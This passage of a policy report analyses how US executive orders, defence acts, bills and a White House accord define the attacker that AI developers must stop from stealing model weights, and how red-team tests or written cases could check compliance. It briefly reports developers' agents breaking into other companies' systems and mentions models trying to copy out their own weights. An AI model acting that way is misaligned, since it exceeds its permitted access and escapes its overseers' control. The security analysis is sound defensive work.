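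But the passage is about data centres for the military and the intelligence agencies. A developer that supplied a model to one of those agencies might have one copy of the weights in such a data centre and several more in ordinary commercial ones, and a thief needs only one copy. The plan treats developers' own security separately and much more mildly, recommending that agencies work with leading developers to protect their innovations from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". That list covers every attacker, so it sets no level of protection, and neither passage binds a company.

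The plan also told agencies to write technical standards for high-security AI data centres. In spring 2026, Rosen and Covino were still urging the White House to speed up that work. The NIST draft on data centre security mentioned earlier came out that summer, about a year after the plan, and as a draft it is not binding.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register (2026) published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order describes the attacker only loosely. One of its aims, quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), is to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". According to Reuters' *Trump signed order to promote advanced AI innovation and security* (2026), the order directs agencies to develop cybersecurity standards for advanced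 AI models. If those standards specified which adversaries a developer should be able to stop, they would be the first federal standards to do so regardless of who buys the model.

Most of the argument over the order was about the government's early access to new models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Early access lets officials find out how dangerous a model is, but it doesn't make the weights harder to steal.

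The access scheme is voluntary, but the title of Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, suggests that companies may not feel free to refuse. Conner reports that the administration still hadn't published its framework in mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

### Guidance from the NSA

Congress has described the attacker more specifically than the White House has, but its law only tells the NSA to give advice. The idea began with the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in the House in June 2025. The bill would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" to defend advanced AI from theft by "threat actors", defined as "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors capable of technology theft".

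The NSA would have had to visit developers' facilities, read their safety frameworks and interview experts. It would also have had to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to secure AI models against states, a description that closely fits RAND. The final report would have been due within 270 days, with a public version.

The bill also told the NSA to identify the levels of security, "if any", that would need substantial government involvement, and to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment. The drafters evidently expected this to alarm people, because they added a clause stating that the passage on security levels did not authorise or require any regulation or enforcement.

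A U.S. Senate version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, named "foreign threat actors" instead. It also asked for guidance on vetting staff, controlling network access and countering espionage.

Neither bill has become a separate law, but Congress put a shorter version into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly defence policy law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), in force since 18 December 2025, requires the NSA to develop guidance to defend AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The agency must identify weaknesses that thieves or saboteurs could use, and the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary most.

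The three phrases cover different thieves. All three cover a Chinese intelligence service, but only the House bill's covers an American crime syndicate with $10 million. None clearly covers a researcher who posts the weights online because she thinks everyone should have them, since she is neither foreign nor highly resourced. The House bill did count insiders among the means of theft, so it would have covered an employee whom a state had bribed. The enacted text is the narrowest of the three and omits both the syndicate and the researcher.

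Guidance on stopping state attackers will probably help against weaker ones too, but companies don't have to follow it. Section 6601 also dropped the deadline, the public version and the question about government involvement. The NSA must publish its guidance, but may do so at a classified level and share it only with those it considers appropriate, so outsiders might never learn what the guidance recommends or who received it.

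### A rule for the Pentagon's suppliers

The same defence act contains the provision closest to a binding requirement. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft. The secretary must then write it into the department's purchasing rules, and Lawfare notes that the standards will become requirements in all relevant contracts. Ferraro, in *CMMC for AI*, calls this "an important first".

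One paragraph has the heading "Highly capable cyber threat actors", but its text directs the secretary to give priority to the most highly capable AI systems that may interest "cyber threat actors". The text therefore applies "highly capable" to the models instead of the attackers. The next paragraph requires contractors to reduce the risks from "the cyber threat actors described" above, but the only description is that they might want the best models, which could also be true of unskilled attackers.

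Congress set the level of protection for the top tier by comparison with other systems instead of by naming an attacker. The strictest requirements must give protection "similar to" that of national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence systems, military command networks and anything that handles classified information. This is demanding by commercial standards, but the category covers a wide range of protection, up to SL5. Many national security systems hold less sensitive secrets, so a contractor could reasonably aim for the lower end.

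The framework should also build, as far as feasible, on standards the Pentagon already uses, including NIST's security publications and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which contractors must hold to handle certain sensitive information. The certification's top level adds 24 requirements that NIST wrote with advanced persistent threats in mind. So the result will probably be a list of controls chosen partly to counter a skilled attacker, even though the contract may never mention that attacker.

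Section 1513 improves in one respect on the European standard, which doesn't define "proportionate protections". Section 1513 requires security in proportion to the national security or foreign policy risk if someone steals or tampers with the technology, so a supplier can't consider only its own losses. The secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which gives companies an argument for leniency.

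The word "acquired" is the main limit on what Section 1513 covers. Suppose a developer sells one model to the Pentagon and keeps a more capable one for its own research. The section covers the weights, source code and training data of the first model. It covers the second only if the developer used that model to build the first in a way that makes it a component. The second is the better target, and in 2026 it might be one the company considered too dangerous to release. A developer with no defence contracts has no duty under the section. The SecureAI procurement plan described earlier has the same gap.

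Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. The secretary had to send Congress a progress report within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, but the report didn't have to be public. Another provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, covers the department's own use of AI and required a report on threats and security measures by 31 August 2026. The law is in force, but a supplier has nothing new to comply with until the requirement appears in its contract.

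### The defence act for 2027 and other bills

By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027 (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the Congress that begins in January. Legal 500 judged the bill's future uncertain and politically complicated (*The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). On 1 December the bill still wasn't final, and lawmakers were pushing to add limits on chip exports to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the current Congress doesn't finish the bill, the new one will have to reintroduce it.

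The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Representative Harrigan in the House, names an attacker. It would have the Pentagon prepare strategies to protect weights from "highly resourced adversaries, including nation-states". It would also have the Pentagon study how the Energy Department guards nuclear secrets and whether the Pentagon should run its own highly secure project to develop advanced AI. These are tasks for officials rather than developers, and the amendment may not have been adopted.

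Other proposals would help the government learn which attackers are trying to break in. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee lists an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme for the Pentagon. Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in June, defines which incidents at the department's AI contractors count. They include theft of weights, attempts by a "foreign adversary" to gain access through compromised staff, and attempts by a model to copy its own weights out of the company. Counting failed attempts is valuable because the government would otherwise learn about an attacker only after a theft had succeeded.

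The most important pending bill for developers in general is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which members of both parties introduced in the House on 23 July. It counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, so, unlike California's law, it would require a report even if the theft injured nobody.

The bill's definition of an incident doesn't describe the thief, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Representative Trahan, says the bill would create this position and give the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. The Under Secretary could require each framework to explain how the company would stop an OC4 operation. However, the summary calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and a developer that opposed the requirement would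 surely cite that word in court. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have made developers follow cybersecurity standards and created an office to review models for national security risks. It expired when that Congress ended. Cybersecurity Dive describes a more modest proposal to have Congress's auditors examine the security of model weights.

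### The Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes internal controls, a team to make sure they work, and an independent external auditor. The controls are meant to detect dangers in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to keep models from hacking or accessing systems they shouldn't.

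These commitments are meant to guard against the model itself, which isn't surprising after a summer in which developers' own agents broke into other companies' systems. None of the controls that Crowell & Moring describe is aimed at someone stealing the model. A company could satisfy its auditor that its models stay contained while a crime syndicate copied the weights. Some of the controls would help against both threats, since a system that detects a model sending out large files may also detect a person doing it.

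The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed on a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date. The reported terms do not require companies to name an attacker in their internal standards, though a company could do so.

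The Accord may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A court hearing a negligence case after a theft might then ask why a developer had no outside auditor, but the Accord wouldn't help it decide which thieves the developer should have expected.

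On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal policy. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The report could recommend that security requirements name an attacker, but the force's announced job is to coordinate and advise.

No document published by CAISI, the NSA, NIST or the defence department between October and early December 2026 appears to name an attacker that developers must stop, though classified guidance may exist. NIST announced that it was changing its vocabulary, after a second order of 29 September told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter note that this order puts no obligations on private companies.

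The table gives the position in early December 2026:

| Measure | Attacker named | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments (July 2023) | Insiders | Nobody | Never formally replaced |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | "Sophisticated threats" to training | All developers above 10^26 operations, by reporting | Revoked January 2025 |
| Chip export rule (January 2025) | None, though it restricted countries | Exporters of advanced chips and closed weights | Withdrawn May 2025 |
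| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | "The most determined and capable nation-state actors", for government data centres | Nobody outside government | Current policy |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (2025) | House: "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors". Senate: "foreign threat actors" | The NSA | Not enacted under its own name |
| Defence act for 2026, section 6601 | "Nation-state adversaries" | The NSA, which must write guidance that developers may ignore | In force |
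| Defence act for 2026, section 1513 | "Cyber threat actors" | Suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, through their contracts | In force, but needs contract rules |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | "Adversaries" | Federal agencies, with voluntary access to developers' models | In force |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | None in its definition of an incident | All frontier developers, if it passes | In the House, under revision |
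| Defence act for 2027 | "Highly resourced adversaries, including nation-states", in one proposed amendment | The Pentagon, if Congress adopts the amendment | Not final |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | None in the reported commitments | Nobody, though six companies signed | First deadline 31 December 2026 |

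## The claim that no developer can stop top state attackers alone

Washington's reluctance to make developers stop nation-states would be sensible if no company could do it. Stated precisely, the claim is that a developer without a government's help can't reliably keep an OC5 operation, one of the handful that a top cyber power cares about most, from stealing the weights of a model it is using. People who make this claim may mean any of three things:

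- A company can't buy the products it would need, because nobody makes them yet.
- Engineers could build the defences, but no company would pay for them while its rivals spent the money on research.
- Some of the defence takes powers that only a state has. A state can check job applicants against secret records, spy on the spies, and threaten a foreign government with sanctions or worse.

It matters why a legislator believes developers can't stop these attackers alone. Security products improve, and a law or subsidy can change what a company is willing to pay for security. But a larger security budget doesn't give a company the right to tap a foreign ministry's phones, and American law forbids it even to break into its attackers' computers.

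### What RAND meant in 2024

The best-known source for the claim is RAND, which wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that carrying out all the level's measures would likely take help from the national security community. Its main reason was that RAND thought no one could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles.

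The researchers did think that engineers could develop what was missing. They excluded from SL5 any measure that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. For example, they recommended an AI version of the hardware security module, a sealed device that uses a secret key without releasing it. The remark about the national security community is based on less analysis, because they studied what companies could do themselves and left government action out of scope.

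RAND's experts disagreed about how hard top state attackers are to stop. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, which would mean a diligent company could manage alone. Others said no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation, so even the government's help wouldn't be enough. A partnership with government would make the difference only if these attackers can be stopped but a company can't do it alone.

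The part about products is also becoming outdated. RAND's own 2026 design for data centres that only run models relies on proven technology. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, and it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". This was only a partial reversal, since running a finished model in isolation is easier than doing research that way, and the company had put little work into physical security to match. But legislators who had written Anthropic's May doubts into law would have needed to reconsider them within six months.

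### Nevo's sprint

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published in 2025 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes how the government might help. In it, Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's report, proposes that two White House offices, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, coordinate a programme lasting two to three years. The programme would aim to make SL5 available in case the country needs it. Whether to require SL5, reward it or leave it voluntary would be decided later.

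The software work is meant to address the size of developers' code, which can run to billions of lines. The NSA and CISA would give companies better methods for finding weaknesses, including in programs whose source code isn't available. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools that rewrite insecure software without changing what it does. It would also fund forms of formal verification that people without special training could use. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified.

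For hardware, the government would license or release technology that it has sometimes refused to share, such as ways to make chips resist tampering or stop them leaking signals. CISA or CAISI would run laboratories where testers could attack AI hardware. The National Science Foundation and DARPA would fund new security features and develop them until companies could take over. The Commerce Department would trace components from the factory to the data centre, including the shipping routes where someone could tamper with them. After that, the government might approve trusted suppliers, support domestic production of the most critical parts, and stockpile those parts as it does oil.

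CISA and the defence agency that handles security clearances would first design screening checks for people with access to sensitive systems. These checks could require changes to employment law, for which Nevo cites nuclear regulation as a precedent. CISA and CAISI would also help companies limit what each insider can copy or change. Staff would have a clear way to tell the government about threats and suspicious approaches, and a few people who could undermine a system alone might eventually get personal protection.

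Most of the money would go to facilities. The Defense and Energy Departments and CAISI would first study whether existing sites could be adapted. One of the two departments would then sponsor small prototypes that run models but don't train them from scratch. The prototypes could also house a model in an emergency, if it were found after training to be too dangerous to leave where it is. If the prototypes worked, the government and industry would build full-scale sites for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and run them through partnerships like those at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

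Finally, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months. They would use zero-days, physical break-ins, deception and real insiders' login details, and companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. The intelligence agencies would also collect information on foreign plans against AI developers, and more industry staff would get clearances to see it.

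By a rough count, only four of the sprint's 15 items need powers or secrets that a company can't buy: the restricted hardware technology, screening with government help, tests that use state methods, and secret intelligence. Most of the rest require money, coordination or common standards. A rich company could pay for its own software verification, for instance, though it would be wasteful for five rivals to pay for the same research. So more of Nevo's plan supports the claim about price than the claim about powers. But a company can't skip the four items that need the state. A well-shielded building, for example, won't make up for failing to find a foreign agent on the staff.

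The 15 items don't include deterrence, perhaps the most distinctive power of a state. The government would learn more about who was attacking, but the programme doesn't cover how it would respond to them.

Nevo also doesn't say how much of the tens of billions would pay for security. Chips and power make any large AI data centre expensive, so the total doesn't show the extra cost of security, which is needed to judge whether a company would build a secure site alone. The timetable is uncertain too. If the programme began in January 2027, it would end between January 2029 and January 2030, and the full-scale sites might take longer because building starts only after the prototypes work. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

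### What developers have said

Anthropic has made the claim most openly. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it quoted RAND on SL5 and warned that its strongest safeguards might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also described SL5 as currently out of reach, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI. Karnofsky was giving his own views, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

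This argument uses "alone" in two senses. In the first, a company acts alone when its rivals haven't accepted the same burden, by agreement or by law, so being careful could make it fall behind. In the second, which is the one RAND meant, a company acts alone when it lacks the skills and resources of security agencies. If every developer signed a pact, Anthropic could stop worrying about its competitors, but it would know no more about the plans of Chinese intelligence.

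The quotation also concerns SL5, a higher level than the one Anthropic had promised to meet before dropping the promise, which was roughly SL4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now only recommends SL4 to the industry, and RAND didn't call that level impossible. Anthropic offered SL5 only as an illustration, and its argument about competition applies to SL4 as well, but that argument is about the cost of security rather than whether a developer can achieve it.

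Anthropic says it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. It aimed them at attackers who don't work for states, and they include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, and control over the software on employees' machines.

It has also been specific about the help it wants. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, an early post, suggested that AI developers cooperate with government as banks do, perhaps as a special part of the country's critical infrastructure. In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) sent the White House eight requests for improving the security of American developers. Four concern intelligence and clearances:

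- classified and unclassified channels for sharing threats
- regular work with intelligence agencies, including those of close allies, to monitor adversaries
- a higher priority for spying on rival AI programmes
- faster security clearances

The other four requests are for NIST standards for AI computing clusters, further standards for confidential computing, incentives through federal purchasing, and a study of stricter requirements for highly autonomous models. The intelligence requests fit the claim about powers well, since no company can meet them for itself. None of the eight requests is for a minimum level of security that every developer must meet, which is surprising because the company now says it can't act without its rivals.

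The director of the Frontier Model Forum testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. His testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), doesn't claim that developers can't stop states alone. The Forum is sometimes a tempting source for the industry's view, as a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Meserole declined to advocate particular policies. He said that new AI capabilities don't demand new kinds of security practice, and he wanted Congress to strengthen existing channels for sharing information before creating others.

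Meserole's testimony and RAND's view that standard principles aren't enough could both be right, though they sound like opposites. Meserole was talking about securing frontier AI in general, including agents that handle untrusted text, while RAND was talking about a determined state trying to steal the weights. His testimony doesn't support attributing the claim to Google or OpenAI, which may disagree with each other and with Anthropic.

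Nevo does discuss those two companies' policies as they stood in 2025. He notes that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for a similar danger. Google DeepMind has since moved to its "Security Level 2+". These are good examples of companies promising too little, but they don't show that the companies were incapable of more.

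### If the claim is true, what should a rule require?

A legislator could name OC5 anyway. The SAFE-AI clause on "sophisticated nation-state actors" does so if a court reads it literally. A duty that nobody can meet is usually a drafting mistake, but if it applies before training starts, it works as a temporary ban, because no company may train the model until somebody can protect it. Anthropic's old promise to pause was somewhat similar, but it covered only one company. A law would at least stop all the American ones. A legislator who wants such a ban should call it one, so that people can debate it openly.

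She could instead require protection only up to OC4, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes for companies' riskiest internal models. Anthropic's industry recommendations are similar. This would leave out the few OC5 operations, but companies might still need help, because RAND's doubts about off-the-shelf products applied to any "determined and capable state actor", and states also carry out OC4 operations. A law naming OC4 would probably need to offer companies threat intelligence and government testing.

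Alternatively, the state could defend against the strongest attackers itself. American nuclear law divides the work roughly this way. Section 50.13 of the federal nuclear regulations, a 1967 rule, excuses a reactor's owner from designing defences specifically against "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The owner must defeat the attacker described in the design basis threat, and the government deals with enemy states. This division suits AI less well, because a foreign state is unlikely to attack a reactor in peacetime but quite likely to try to steal a model.

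Nevo comes closest to this third course. He assigns each piece of work to named agencies but does not give them a legal duty that a developer could enforce. IST's *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI* argues that the country must treat protection from nation-state attack as a national security priority. Yet the draft SL5 standard from the task force that IST founded makes the company responsible for nearly all the controls.

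A state can also reduce the number of attackers. Companies can agree among themselves on the kind of safety regime Anthropic has in mind, but only governments can bring a foreign intelligence service into it.

A law could combine the second and third courses. The company would have to stop OC4 and keep its site ready for government tests and advice. The government would have to screen key staff, warn the company about known operations, and regularly test its defences by attacking them. If an OC5 operation succeeded anyway, the company would be liable only if it had neglected its own duties. The government would still need two years or more before it could do its part. Until then, the legislator would have to choose between forbidding the most dangerous models and accepting that a top state might steal one.

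### Objections to the claim

Companies could use the claim as an excuse. Williams and Freund fear that other developers will cite Anthropic's rewrite when they weaken their own commitments. But they accept that the collective action problem is real, and they think honesty about limits is better than promises a company won't keep. They also argue that Anthropic's own reasoning about collective action implies that it should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed legislation, as described earlier.

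The best way to stop the claim from becoming an excuse is to keep it narrow. Even if nobody can achieve SL5, a company has no reason to stay at SL2. A company that can't promise a result can still promise an effort, and Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals. A regulator could also ask any company that says a goal is impossible what it has tried. Anthropic would have a decent answer, though its *Previous goals* (2026) also says that it moved the first phase of its secure research prototype from May to September to put more people on ordinary security improvements. That was probably sensible, but it shows that a goal can look impossible partly because a company has put other work first.

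Taxpayers might also object to spending tens of billions of dollars on protecting some of the world's most valuable companies. Nevo replies with the externality argument, using the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, which wouldn't hurt the company's peacetime profits. This justifies some public spending, but not letting developers use the sites for free. The government would own the sites, so it could charge developers rent, though Nevo doesn't discuss who would pay for their use.

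A harder objection is that governments suffer breaches too. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme and American nuclear plants among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. It cites 2017 press reports that breaches had shaken the NSA and that WikiLeaks claimed to have the CIA's hacking tools. One of RAND's figures for the scale of state hacking, 231 American operations in 2011, comes from secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor with a security clearance, took from the NSA.

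These cases are strong evidence that clearances and government buildings don't guarantee security, but weaker evidence against government help in general. An intelligence agency has to let thousands of people read its secrets, while a developer can let most of its staff use a model without giving them the ability to copy the weights. The agencies have also learned from their failures. A legislator should expect a partnership to make theft less likely and more expensive for the thief, but should still plan for a theft.

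The most serious drawback of a partnership may be political, because a company whose best model can run safely only in a government-owned building will find it hard to refuse the government's requests. Outsiders would also see less, because the NSA's test results would probably be classified. The CIA's role would need particular care, since the law that created the agency bars it from internal security functions. American developers also employ many foreign researchers, who might not pass the screening.

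Nevo's main answer is that the programme creates an option and forces nobody to use it. That helps only until the government requires its use. Companies also have their own reasons to want secrecy. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when information that companies volunteer to agencies could become public. The request is fair, but granting it would hardly make the arrangement more open. A law could reduce the danger by having one agency run the tests and another buy the models, and by requiring the testers to report to Congress and publish whether each developer had passed. The public would then know roughly how well the defences worked without learning how to get past them.

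## Whether anyone can check that a named attacker would be stopped

Testers can't publish whether a developer passed until someone decides what counts as passing. If the law names OC4, deciding that requires predicting what 100 skilled people could do with a year, $10 million and a state's support. A company can hire testers to imitate parts of such an operation, but they won't have a foreign state's legal protection or its agents inside the company's suppliers. Critics can therefore object that a regulator couldn't enforce a named-attacker requirement fairly.

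### Where the experts disagree

The objection is much stronger for some attackers than for others. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain. At SL3, some wanted the whole level to be slightly stricter or looser, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. At SL4 and SL5, opinions ranged from the view that SL3 is already enough to the view that nothing would seriously hinder OC5.

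Their estimates were similar for ordinary hacking, such as stealing passwords or exploiting outdated software, but varied widely for physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, the recruitment of employees, and access to isolated networks. These methods matter most when defending against states, but there is less public evidence to settle disagreements about them, because academics seldom study some of them and only a few attackers use others.

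Two of the disputes concern measures that a regulator would want to rely on. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. They disagreed just as strongly about limits on outgoing data, which some thought extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, and others thought ineffective and very disruptive.

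RAND found more agreement about which measures belong at each level than about which of them contribute most to security. This helps a regulator who wants to publish a list, because experts may endorse the same list for different reasons. But it makes substitutions hard to judge. If a company wants to replace hardware data limits with better staff vetting, reviewers may disagree widely about how much protection it would lose.

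Suppose a law requires developers to stop OC4 operations, and the regulator accuses a company of falling short. The company's expert testifies that its SL3 measures are enough, the regulator's expert testifies that they aren't, and both are sincere. Without a break-in as evidence, the judge may well decide against whichever side has the burden of proof. The regulator will seldom win if she has the burden, and even a very careful company might lose if the burden is on it. The legislature should therefore say explicitly who has the burden, which matters more as the named attacker gets stronger. A rule naming OC2 would cause few such disputes, because experts mostly agree about what stops OC2.

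### How often, and out of how many attempts

The law would also need to define success, because RAND's definitions give no percentages. If each operation has a probability *p* of success and the attackers make *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The earlier example, with a 5 percent chance and ten attempts, gives 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The table shows what happens with other numbers, all of them illustrative:

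| Chance that one operation succeeds | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 40 percent | 99 percent |
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent |

A company that stops 95 percent of operations could therefore be quite safe or almost certain to lose its weights, depending on how often states try. A usable rule has to specify both a success rate and a number of attempts. For example, it could require at least a 90 percent chance of stopping all of ten OC4 operations, which means each operation could have at most about a 1 percent chance of succeeding.

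These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is rarely quite true. If the only danger is a single hidden flaw that every attacker would find, the chance stays at 5 percent even after ten attempts. If attackers learn from their failures, the chance could be higher than 40 percent. The company can learn too, but only from the attempts it notices.

Repeated attempts also affect RAND's method, which counts an attack as infeasible if its chance of success is at most 20 percent. If that chance is 15 percent, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 80 percent of the time. The chance of losing the weights may differ, since the attack may be only one step in a theft. RAND warns that many attempts raise the odds, but its threshold doesn't account for this, and a drafter who used its lists of controls would also be adopting that threshold.

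Testing a system against such a standard would take a very long time. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of operations succeed, a regulator would need to see 59 independent test attacks all fail. If each attack took eight months, like the CISA test described earlier, running them one after another would take 39 years.

She can learn something useful much sooner, though. Suppose she initially thinks a system is equally likely to let in 5 percent or 50 percent of operations. If four test attacks in a row fail, she can be about 93 percent sure that the rate is 5 percent. A few tests can therefore identify a bad system, even though they can't certify an exact success rate. Both calculations apply only to attackers about as strong as the test team.

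### What happened when auditors arrived

Companies could instead certify themselves, but this worked badly in two of the American programmes that Mitch and colleagues studied. In the early years of the health privacy law HIPAA, the Department of Health and Human Services mostly relied on hospitals, insurers and others to assess their own security, and rarely audited them formally unless it had received a complaint or breach report. When it began proactively auditing a sample of them, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic protections for electronic health records.

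The Pentagon also found problems at contractors that vouched for their own cybersecurity. Audits of a sample in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor authentication, handled known software flaws poorly, or didn't protect sensitive information well. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to have an independent assessment before they can win certain contracts.

Multifactor authentication is about as easy to check as any control in this debate, yet contractors still vouched for security they didn't have. A company would find it even easier to persuade itself that it could stop an OC4 attacker, since nobody could disprove that by looking at a login screen. These cases are good evidence for outside checks under any kind of rule. They aren't evidence for requiring a list of controls instead of naming an attacker, because neither programme tested whether a particular attacker would fail.

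Audits can be poor too. According to Mitch and colleagues, independent researchers found that some of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses. The health department's inspector general concluded in 2024 that its audits were too narrow to properly assess how well electronic records were protected. The department's investigative staff also fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60 people, while the law covered more than a million organisations.

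An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to visit and could spend months on each. But it would need more skilled inspectors, especially under an outcome-based rule, where someone has to judge whether a security plan would work. Those judgements depend on risk assessments, which small health care providers struggled even to write. Frontier developers can afford to hire people to write them, but the government would have to hire people who can tell when a well-written plan is wrong.

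### Attacking the company as a test

Nuclear regulators check whether plants would stop the named attacker partly by staging attacks. Since 2005, American law has required mock assaults on nuclear power plants at least once every three years. The mock attackers' numbers, weapons and training can follow the design basis threat fairly closely. A mock OC4 operation is much harder to stage, because a real one might use an undisclosed flaw that the testers don't know about, or threaten an employee's family, which the testers must not do.

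Gekker and colleagues say that companies can generally buy tests that imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 ones, though these are often expensive. No commercial service can fully imitate OC5. They also warn that companies often give testers too little money, forbid them from trying certain things, or have no way to ensure that anyone fixes what they find. A company can therefore pass a test even though a real attacker could easily break in. There is no standard specification for elite tests yet, so two companies that each report passing "advanced" testing may have faced very different opponents. An outsider could check how a company was tested by asking for its testers' instructions.

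Government teams can come closer to matching a state attacker, but they are hard to get. Mitch and colleagues report chronic staffing problems and heavy demand from the military, and CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025. Developers may also be reluctant to let officials into their networks, because the testers would see trade secrets and any weakness they found could attract more regulation.

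To build trust, Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the company's defenders watch the attack and adjust their methods during it. These exercises probably help improve security, but they seem a poor way to certify it because the defenders know that an attack is under way. A regulator should keep them separate from surprise attacks and count only the surprise attacks towards a pass.

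If the testers steal the weights, they have shown that the company can't stop an attacker who is at least as skilled. If they fail, the result is much less clear, for the reasons given above. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which grades developers' policies, gave one company only 10 percent for proving that its protections would be sufficient, even though the company had promised advanced security testing. The reviewers called such testing a way to gather evidence rather than proof, and wanted the company to explain in advance why its measures would be enough.

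### Arguing that the attacker would fail

That explanation could be a written case. The company would list the ways an OC4 operation might reach the weights, explain what would stop each one, and give evidence that the defence works. Independent experts would then look for routes the company had missed. They can consider one part of the operation at a time, asking, for example, who maintains the cooling system and which machines it connects to.

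She should also avoid averaging the results. RAND points out that very different attack methods can give a thief separate routes to the weights, and that extra protection on one route doesn't compensate for a gap in another. Suppose there are five independent routes, and an attacker who tries them all has a 2 percent chance on each. The chance that at least one works is almost 10 percent. If the company halves the risk on four routes but the fifth, a forgotten backup, has a 30 percent chance of theft, the total rises to about 33 percent.

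One weakness of written cases is that reviewers will disagree about them, as RAND's experts did. A regulator could reveal the disagreement by asking each panel member to separately estimate the chance of a successful OC4 operation before they discuss the case. If nine reviewers' estimates all fall between 1 and 5 percent, she has a reasonable basis for approval. If the estimates run from 1 to 60 percent, an average would hide that nobody knows the real chance. She could then order a test of whatever the reviewers disagree about.

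### Measuring how long a theft would take

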